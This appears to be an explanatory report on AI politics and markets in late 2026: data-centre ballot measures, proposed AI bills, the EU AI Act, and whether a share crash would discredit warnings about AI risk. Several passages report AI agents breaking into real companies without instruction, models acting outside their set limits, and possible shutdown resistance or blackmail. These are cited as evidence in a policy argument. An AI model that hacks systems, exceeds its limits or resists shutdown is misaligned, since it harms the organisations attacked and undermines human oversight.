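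### The election came before the worst of the sell-off

The events of autumn 2026 are a poor test of whether crashes lead to regulation, because the political backlash came first. On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress, and voters in ten states backed restrictions in 40 of 41 local measures on data centres, according to Trapnell (2026), *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Over the whole year, restrictions won in 46 of the 47 measures decided, according to a Ballotpedia scorecard cited by Chen (2026), *Election results 2026*.

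Four Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. Anthropic's TPU deal covers about one gigawatt, 40 times as much. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it (The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026)).

These were mostly small places. Slade, Stockton and colleagues count 265,967 votes on the measures in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, an average of under 6,000 each, with 77% in favour of restrictions. But they also count at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who had supported a federal moratorium on data centres, and six winning governors who wanted one. Their outlet campaigns against big technology companies, so a neutral source might have been stricter about what to count.

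Few voters seem to have been thinking about loss of control over AI. Keith Durkin, a professor at Ohio Northern University, told Fox 2 Detroit that people across Ohio worried about electricity bills and the power grid (*How data centers lost in the midterm elections*, 2026). In an NBC exit poll, 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote (MeriTalk, *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*). The poll combined the two subjects, so it doesn't measure how many people feared AI itself.

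The election probably caused part of the fall in AI shares, but it's hard to say how much. The Nasdaq had peaked four weeks earlier, after a rise in interest rates. Stanciuc notes that on 4 November, with the results mostly known, the Dow rose 3%, its best day after a midterm election since 1982. The sharp fall came a day later. Investors may have needed time to work out what a Democratic Congress could do to data centres, or something else may have alarmed them.

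If fear of regulation helped cause the losses, that weakens the argument that a crash would open a political window for regulation. AI companies in 2027 will be able to tell legislators that even the prospect of rules wiped out trillions of dollars of savings, whereas nobody in 1933 could plausibly blame the crash on securities laws that didn't yet exist.

### What politicians have proposed since

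Democrats want to introduce many AI bills when they take control of Congress in January. The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders also wants such a ban. Abdul El-Sayed, newly elected to the Senate from Michigan, wants a technical agency with enforcement powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration. Manny Rutinel, who won a House seat in Colorado, proposes mandatory incident reports and independent reviews before major releases.

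These ideas all arose without a crash. A bill requiring independent security audits of the most powerful models was already before Congress in August, when Trump said that legislators wanted to regulate the industry "out of business" (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump Says Congress Wants to Regulate AI Industry ‘Out of Business’* (2026)). Accidents also contributed a lot to the more recent demands. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) links the renewed calls for stricter oversight to fears of rogue agents, and describes a series of outages that disrupted email, air travel and banking. The Trump administration says those outages were unconnected.

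Trump threatened before the election to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each house. Even the bipartisan permitting bill that Congress just passed fell two votes short of two-thirds in the Senate and 35 short in the House. Safety bills would need far more Republican support than they have had so far, though one Republican, Senator Josh Hawley, has proposed making AI developers liable for harm. Congress could also hold hearings and investigations, which don't need Trump's signature, or attach AI rules to a spending bill that he needed to sign, which is how it cut back the Dodd-Frank derivatives rule in 2014.

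The permitting bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, makes it easier to build data centres, power lines, pipelines and mines. It passed the Senate 62–33 in November and the House 249–176 on 1 December, and Mother Jones' *Congress passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill* (2026) reports that Trump supports it. It sets a two-year timeline for major environmental reviews and gives opponents 150 days to bring many kinds of lawsuit (Down To Earth's *US House passes bill to fast-track energy projects, limit environmental scrutiny* (2026)). Local zoning is separate, so a town that has banned data centres can probably still keep them out.

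Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer call the bill a covert bailout that the industry wanted passed before the new Congress began. The timing only partly supports this claim. The bill's sponsors held a news conference on it on 30 September, before AI shares began to fall, so it didn't start as a response to the sell-off. But senators approved it during the sell-off, and 15 Democrats voted for it only weeks after their party had campaigned against data centres.

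Their opinion article describes other help from the administration. They say that the SEC signalled over the summer that some data-centre debt would be exempt from important rules, and that on 12 November the White House urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents. Limiting liability would matter more for safety, because a developer that doesn't have to pay for a break-in by its own AI agents has less reason to contain them.

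Trump also pressed Nvidia's board to bring back Jensen Huang, which critics called the first government bailout of the AI industry, according to Common Dreams' *Too Big to Fail* (2026). No public money went to Nvidia, but Common Dreams also reports that Trump heavily implied he would protect Huang from prosecution over possible breaches of export controls. Those controls are among the few binding rules on who can get advanced AI chips, so waiving them to support a share price would weaken compute governance.

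Some Democrats want to rule out bailouts in advance. Two House members introduced a resolution on 29 October against emergency lending to insolvent AI companies, and Senator Adam Schiff planned a Senate version (Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026)). Neither would be binding, and the House has reversed itself on a bailout before. It voted down the bank rescue on 29 September 2008, the S&P 500 fell almost 9% that day, and the House passed a revised version four days later.

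### Europe since the sell-off

The EU had already relaxed part of its AI Act before AI shares fell. Amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 or August 2028. The official reasons were late technical standards and unprepared national authorities, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The delay doesn't cover the separate rules for developers of general-purpose models, whom the European Commission has been able to fine since August.

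Nothing reported since the sell-off suggests that the EU is retreating further from AI regulation. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had and what they changed afterwards (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It is also pushing again for a global agreement on AI, in the hope that the midterms have weakened Trump. A ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent began to apply on 2 December. Falling share prices don't explain the ban, which legislators had approved months earlier, or the Commission's questions, which followed incidents.

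### Rules that slow building and rules that reduce danger

Many of these measures would change how fast companies build data centres without changing how they test or release models.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on building | Effect on how safely companies develop AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local bans on data centres | Approved by voters in dozens of places | Slows it, unless builders go elsewhere | None |
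| Texas moratorium | Promised by the governor-elect | Slows it a lot in one of the biggest markets | None |
| Federal permitting act | Passed by Congress | Speeds it up | None |
| Incident reports and reviews before release | Proposed | Little | Positive, if regulators act on what they learn |
| Ban on superintelligence | Proposed | Could remove a reason to build | Positive, if governments can enforce it |
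| Limits on cyber liability | Urged by the White House | Little | Negative |
| EU questions and fines for model developers | In force | Little | Positive, if the Commission uses its powers |

Limits on construction could still help by delaying stronger models, but companies that already own large data centres would face fewer new competitors. A moratorium that voters want because of their electricity bills might end as soon as developers agreed to pay for their own power plants, even if the models were no safer.

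Governments could instead use permission to build as a bargaining tool. AI companies need land, grid connections and permits more urgently than most other things governments control, and a legislature could offer these only to companies that let independent inspectors test their models. In the permitting act, Congress did ask for something in return for faster approvals: it told the federal energy regulator to make large data centres pay the grid costs of their own demand. That addresses the complaint about electricity bills but not the danger from the AI models running in the data centres.

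## Would a crash discredit warnings about AI risk?

Legislators are unlikely to demand safety tests in return for building permits unless they believe that AI models could be dangerous. Much of that belief comes from researchers and campaigners who correctly predicted that AI would improve quickly. After a crash, their opponents could say that the danger had been exaggerated, as the companies' value had been.

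### Why advocates are exposed

Leicht expects a crash to delay AI only slightly but to badly damage the debate about AI policy. He wrote *Bubble Politics* after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, when policymakers were already asking whether the model was a flop.

He says that serious work on AI policy starts from the belief that "we're early", meaning that AI will matter more than markets and institutions expect. Someone who has spent years telling legislators that the market underestimates AI will look wrong when the market falls, even if the models are still getting better. Leicht predicts four consequences:

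- Advocates lose credibility. To persuade policymakers, they have tended to cite the most impressive test results and investment figures and keep quiet about their doubts. Policymakers keep old memos and will compare them with what happened. AI developers made the boldest predictions, so they are the most exposed.
- Policies that favour AI companies, such as faster permits and subsidies, lose support. Environmentalists, unions and copyright campaigners who opposed them can point to the losses.
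- Proposals to prevent catastrophes also lose support, because they usually depend on a belief in fast progress. They had few friends to begin with, since the right disliked regulation and the left doubted that AI was advancing so fast.
- Populist attacks on AI become more attractive, because a politician can use the crash as an excuse to ignore the experts.

The left no longer seems as doubtful about AI risk as it did when he wrote. In an October 2026 poll, 40% of Democrats saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction, compared with 24% of Republicans, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

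Leicht also expected losses to produce anger at AI, but this autumn the anger came before the losses. Steve Sostick, an analyst at Interactive Brokers, thinks the anger "really turned the tide" for AI shares (The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026)). A longer slump could still add to that anger.

### What share prices leave out

A share price is an estimate of future profits. In simplified form, a company that sells AI is worth

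$$V = \sum_t \frac{(p_t - c_t)\,q_t}{(1+r)^t}$$

where $q_t$ is the amount it sells in year $t$, $p_t$ is the price, $c_t$ is the cost of supplying each unit, and $r$ is the yearly return that investors require. The danger from a model depends on what it can do, which affects this formula only through what customers will pay. Several things can make $V$ collapse while the models keep improving.

Competition can cut AI developers' profits without making their models less dangerous. Suppose a model does work worth $100 to a customer and costs $20 to run. A developer with no rivals could charge nearly $100 and earn nearly $80. If a rival offers an equally good model for $25, the developer can't charge more than that, and its profit falls to $5. More people can also afford the model at the lower price.

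Something like this frightened investors in January 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a cheap open-weight model that reasoned nearly as well as the best American models. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day. Anyone who feared misuse had reason to worry more, because strong AI had become cheaper and easier to get. Leicht thinks the market overreacted to R1 after underreacting to OpenAI's o-series, which had introduced this kind of reasoning.

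Interest rates also affect what AI companies are worth, whatever their models can do. Croucher notes that ten-year US government bonds were yielding almost 5% when Anthropic listed, and that the Federal Reserve was still raising rates. When investors require a higher return, distant profits and slow research projects are worth less today.

Leicht adds that some AI investments can succeed only if others fail. If either the big developers or the companies that build apps on their models keep most of the revenue from AI, the other group will struggle. Investors have backed both groups, so some will lose money however well AI does.

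Being right about AI doesn't guarantee a profit. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, became known in 2024 for arguing that artificial general intelligence could arrive by 2027, and then started a hedge fund to invest in AI. The fund collapsed in July 2026, although the stock market was calm. Shapira (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Went on a Hacking RAMPAGE*, discussed the collapse in the same broadcast as news that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into real companies.

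The economist Tyler Cowen asks people who expect AI to end in disaster why they don't short the market, meaning bet on falling prices. Shapira takes up this challenge in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. The obvious answer is that the bet would rarely pay off, because short sellers would probably lose money on rising shares if AI goes well, and no one would be alive to collect if AI kills everyone.

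Shapira concedes more to Cowen on interest rates. People who expected to die soon, or to become vastly richer, would have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer them higher rates. Rates aren't extreme, which suggests that most savers expect neither. But that is evidence about what savers believe, and few of them have studied AI.

### When a crash would be evidence

Share prices do carry some information about capability, so a crash should sometimes make people less worried. How much less depends on its cause. Let $D$ mean that dangerous AI arrives within five years, and $C$ that a particular kind of crash happens. Bayes' rule gives the revised probability of $D$:

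$$P(D \mid C) = \frac{P(C \mid D)\,P(D)}{P(C \mid D)\,P(D) + P(C \mid \text{not } D)\,P(\text{not } D)}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that dangerous AI is near. They think a crash caused by debt or interest rates has a 30% chance of happening whether or not dangerous AI is near. They think a crash caused by stalled models has a 3% chance if dangerous AI is near and a 30% chance if it isn't.

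| What the person learns | Chance of dangerous AI within five years |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% |
| AI shares have crashed, for unknown reasons | 19% |
| Debt or interest rates caused the crash | 30% |
| Stalled models caused the crash | 4% |

Some extra doubt about warnings of AI risk is reasonable on the day of a crash, but once the cause is known, that doubt should either disappear or grow a lot.

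Capability tests are a more direct guide than share prices to whether warnings about AI are right. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit writes that he had thought progress in 2025 might be very fast, with AI completing eight-hour tasks half the time by August. He judged that progress had probably been only somewhat faster than its historical rate, even though developers had used far more reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. He concluded that artificial general intelligence before 2029 had become substantially less likely. This was a good reason to give warnings of its early arrival less weight, and it didn't involve any fall in share prices.

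David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, drew a much broader conclusion that month, writing that the "Doomer narratives were wrong" (Fortune, 2025). He said they had predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself and leave its rivals behind. But the leading models scored about the same, kept overtaking each other and were becoming more specialised, according to the text in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025). That was reasonable evidence against a single runaway leader in 2025, but weak evidence against other dangers, since several developers can reach a dangerous ability at about the same time.

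Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* pointed out that GPT-5 was exactly on METR's trend for time horizons, and raised the worry that people like Sacks would feel falsely secure. It also cited METR's finding that AI agents in early 2025 often wrote code that worked but needed repairs before anyone could use it. Time horizons may therefore overstate how useful the models are.

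A crash caused by weak demand would justify much less worry about AI risk over the next few years if customers were leaving every major developer because the models kept making the same mistakes, and if new models trained with more compute did no better on private tests. Those tests would have to cover hacking and other dangerous skills, since a model can be bad at accounting and still be good at hacking. Even then, existing models would be as dangerous as before.

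The autumn of 2026 looks different. Analysts quoted by The Standard blamed heavy spending, debt and unpopularity. Martin, in *Is the AI stock bubble finally bursting?*, says that AI clearly works, but that the internet also worked and still crashed the markets. The closest thing to a stall is OpenAI's GPT-6.2. Anthropic's sales were growing quickly while OpenAI's were flat.

### Is talk of catastrophe a sales pitch?

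Some critics see warnings about AI risk and high AI share prices as connected. Karpf argues in *GPT5 and the end of naive AI futurism* that the AI economy depends on the belief that progress will keep accelerating. Today's models can't replace a doctor or a lawyer, so only much better ones could justify the investment. AI's boosters and its doomers both believe such models are coming, so a crash that discredited one group would discredit the other. AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, says the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry.

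A warning about AI risk can help a company raise money and still be true. Saying that a product could take over the world implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, and both OpenAI and Anthropic attracted early staff and money partly by promising to develop AI safely.

Marketing also doesn't explain who gives the warnings. Mark Zuckerberg has had at least as much AI to sell as Dario Amodei, yet in 2016 he called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", which seems unlikely to have been an attempt to promote a company that was about to sell shares. Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO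 push*.

Sacks saw politics behind the resignation and suggested it was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Sacks has interests of his own, as a venture capitalist who has invested in SpaceX.

His argument had also changed in a year. In 2025 he said that AI was not advancing as the doomers had predicted. By September 2026 he was telling developers to make their products safe or "step aside", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He still thought the risks were manageable, but he no longer cited slow progress as the reason.

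### When warnings cost money

If warnings were mainly marketing, we would expect a company to stress them when it sells its shares, and at first sight Anthropic did. Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in its prospectus, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models that might resist shutdown or resort to blackmail (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

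But the length of a risk section is a poor measure of danger. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic's has 69,800 words and Meta's has 15,600. The second longest, at 50,400, was from Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that isn't generally seen as a threat to humanity. Companies list every risk they can think of partly because shareholders can sue over the ones they leave out.

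Mowshowitz read the prospectus closely and found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated aligning its models as a fairly ordinary problem, and played down the danger "quite a lot". He thinks the company wanted to sound as normal as possible. Mowshowitz worries about extinction himself and would find most prospectuses inadequate on the subject. Still, playing down the danger is nearly the opposite of what the marketing theory predicts.

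Anthropic had reasons to sound normal. In June it had suggested that the world should have the option of pausing frontier development, which led The New York Times to ask, in *Anthropic’s Call for A.I. Nonproliferation*, how risky it was to invest in such companies. Then on 15 October Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, who oversees the city's pension funds, urged Anthropic to pause its listing until it had dealt with concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development (CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO*). Invoking Amodei's own call for a slowdown, he wrote that the company should be as prudent about the timing of its share sale as about frontier development.

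The city's funds had about $7 million of their $330 billion in Anthropic, or 0.002%. That stake would grow automatically after the listing because the funds track a share index that Anthropic was expected to join (Daily Sabah, *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns*).

Anthropic listed five weeks later and raised a record sum, so neither the letter nor the warnings scared away many buyers. Investors might be more nervous in a funding squeeze. A company trying to raise money would then have a strong reason to soften its warnings, and policymakers would hear fewer frank statements from the people who know the models best.

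Anthropic also told investors that a serious safety incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry. Each company therefore has a reason to hope its rivals keep quiet too.

The law, however, gives AI companies a reason to disclose risks. On 14 October prosecutors from eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that it concealed risks and had inadequate safeguards. Shareholders may also sue a listed company that hides a danger.

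### What polls can measure

To test whether a crash discredits warnings about AI risk, pollsters would have to ask the same question before and after it. Pew Research Center happened to do this around the DeepSeek shock. In August 2024, 51% of Americans said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. In June 2025, 50% did, a difference too small to be meaningful. This is a weak test, though, because investors sold Nvidia after hearing that AI had become cheaper, which was no reason to think the technology had been oversold.

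Two polls from September 2026 provide a good baseline for American opinion before the sell-off. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 American adults that ended on 28 September, eight days before the Nasdaq peaked. In that survey, 64% of adults and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, while only 8% of adults thought it was developing too slowly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a poll that found Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. If pollsters repeat these questions in the new year, the answers will show whether the sell-off changed many minds.

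A crash may weaken people's fear of extinction from AI more than their fear of hacking. The October poll reported by The Pulse of NH found that 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, 65% a high risk of many jobs disappearing, and 33% a high risk of human extinction. Agents have already hacked companies, and a fall in share prices would not be a reason to stop worrying about that. Fear of extinction depends more on forecasts about much stronger models, and people may trust those forecasts less after a crash.

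Policymakers' views are harder to track. After R1, Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry to compete harder. After GPT-5, some officials decided that the danger had been exaggerated. These reactions implied opposite things about AI progress, but both weakened the case for caution. Trump also dismissed the warnings without a crash, calling them a "hoax" in September 2026, when share prices were close to their peak.

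### Evidence that doesn't depend on markets

The incidents of summer 2026 gave warnings about AI risk a different kind of support. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to Anthropic on 10 August about the break-ins that its models had carried out. In a second letter on 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not released its logs or fully answered most of his questions. One question was how often in the past year a model that Anthropic used internally had acted outside the limits set for it, and the answer would matter just as much if Anthropic's shares halved.

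By the end of September, METR had testified to the Senate about such incidents and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both came after the collapse of Aschenbrenner's fund, which evidently didn't stop officials from taking AI risk seriously. However, a market crash would be a much bigger embarrassment than the collapse of one hedge fund.

The incidents support only part of what advocates say. They show that current agents can break into real systems without being told to, though people disagree about how alarming that is. One explanation for the break-ins is that Claude believed it was in a simulation, but Shapira dismisses this as an excuse. Amodei's warning about a swarm taking over much of the internet went much further, and its deadline is September 2027. If no model has come close to doing that by then, he will lose credibility whatever the market does.

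### Should advocates keep quiet after a crash?

Leicht advises people whose reputations rest on bold claims about investment and AI progress to "do nothing" after a crash and go into hiding until interest revives. An advocate might truthfully say that they had predicted better models and never promised high share prices, but Leicht thinks that repeating this in public would only remind policymakers of the old claims. He also thinks it is too late to hedge. In his view, policymakers easily recognised Sam Altman's 2025 suggestion that there was a bubble as an attempt to protect Altman's credibility.

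The advice to stay quiet makes sense for anyone who has used investment totals as proof that AI matters. For most others it looks risky, because it leaves opponents to explain the crash. Sacks offered an explanation of GPT-5 within days, and few legislators would have looked up METR's graph. Advocates who stayed quiet also could not ask for safety conditions on an AI rescue, which Congress might approve within weeks.

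The Redwood researcher took a better approach by saying publicly which of his expectations had been wrong and why. People who admit mistakes lose some credibility at first, but those who speak only when events support their views would probably lose more in the end. Nobody has tested which approach works better on legislators.

Leicht's advice doesn't apply to evaluators who report what current models do, since they have no failed forecast to hide. He also thinks a small crash could help by separating the policy debate from product launches, as long as serious people keep their credibility. In his view, the launches distract from some of the worst risks, such as models that developers use internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test, so a policymaker who judged AI by its products or share prices would have missed them.
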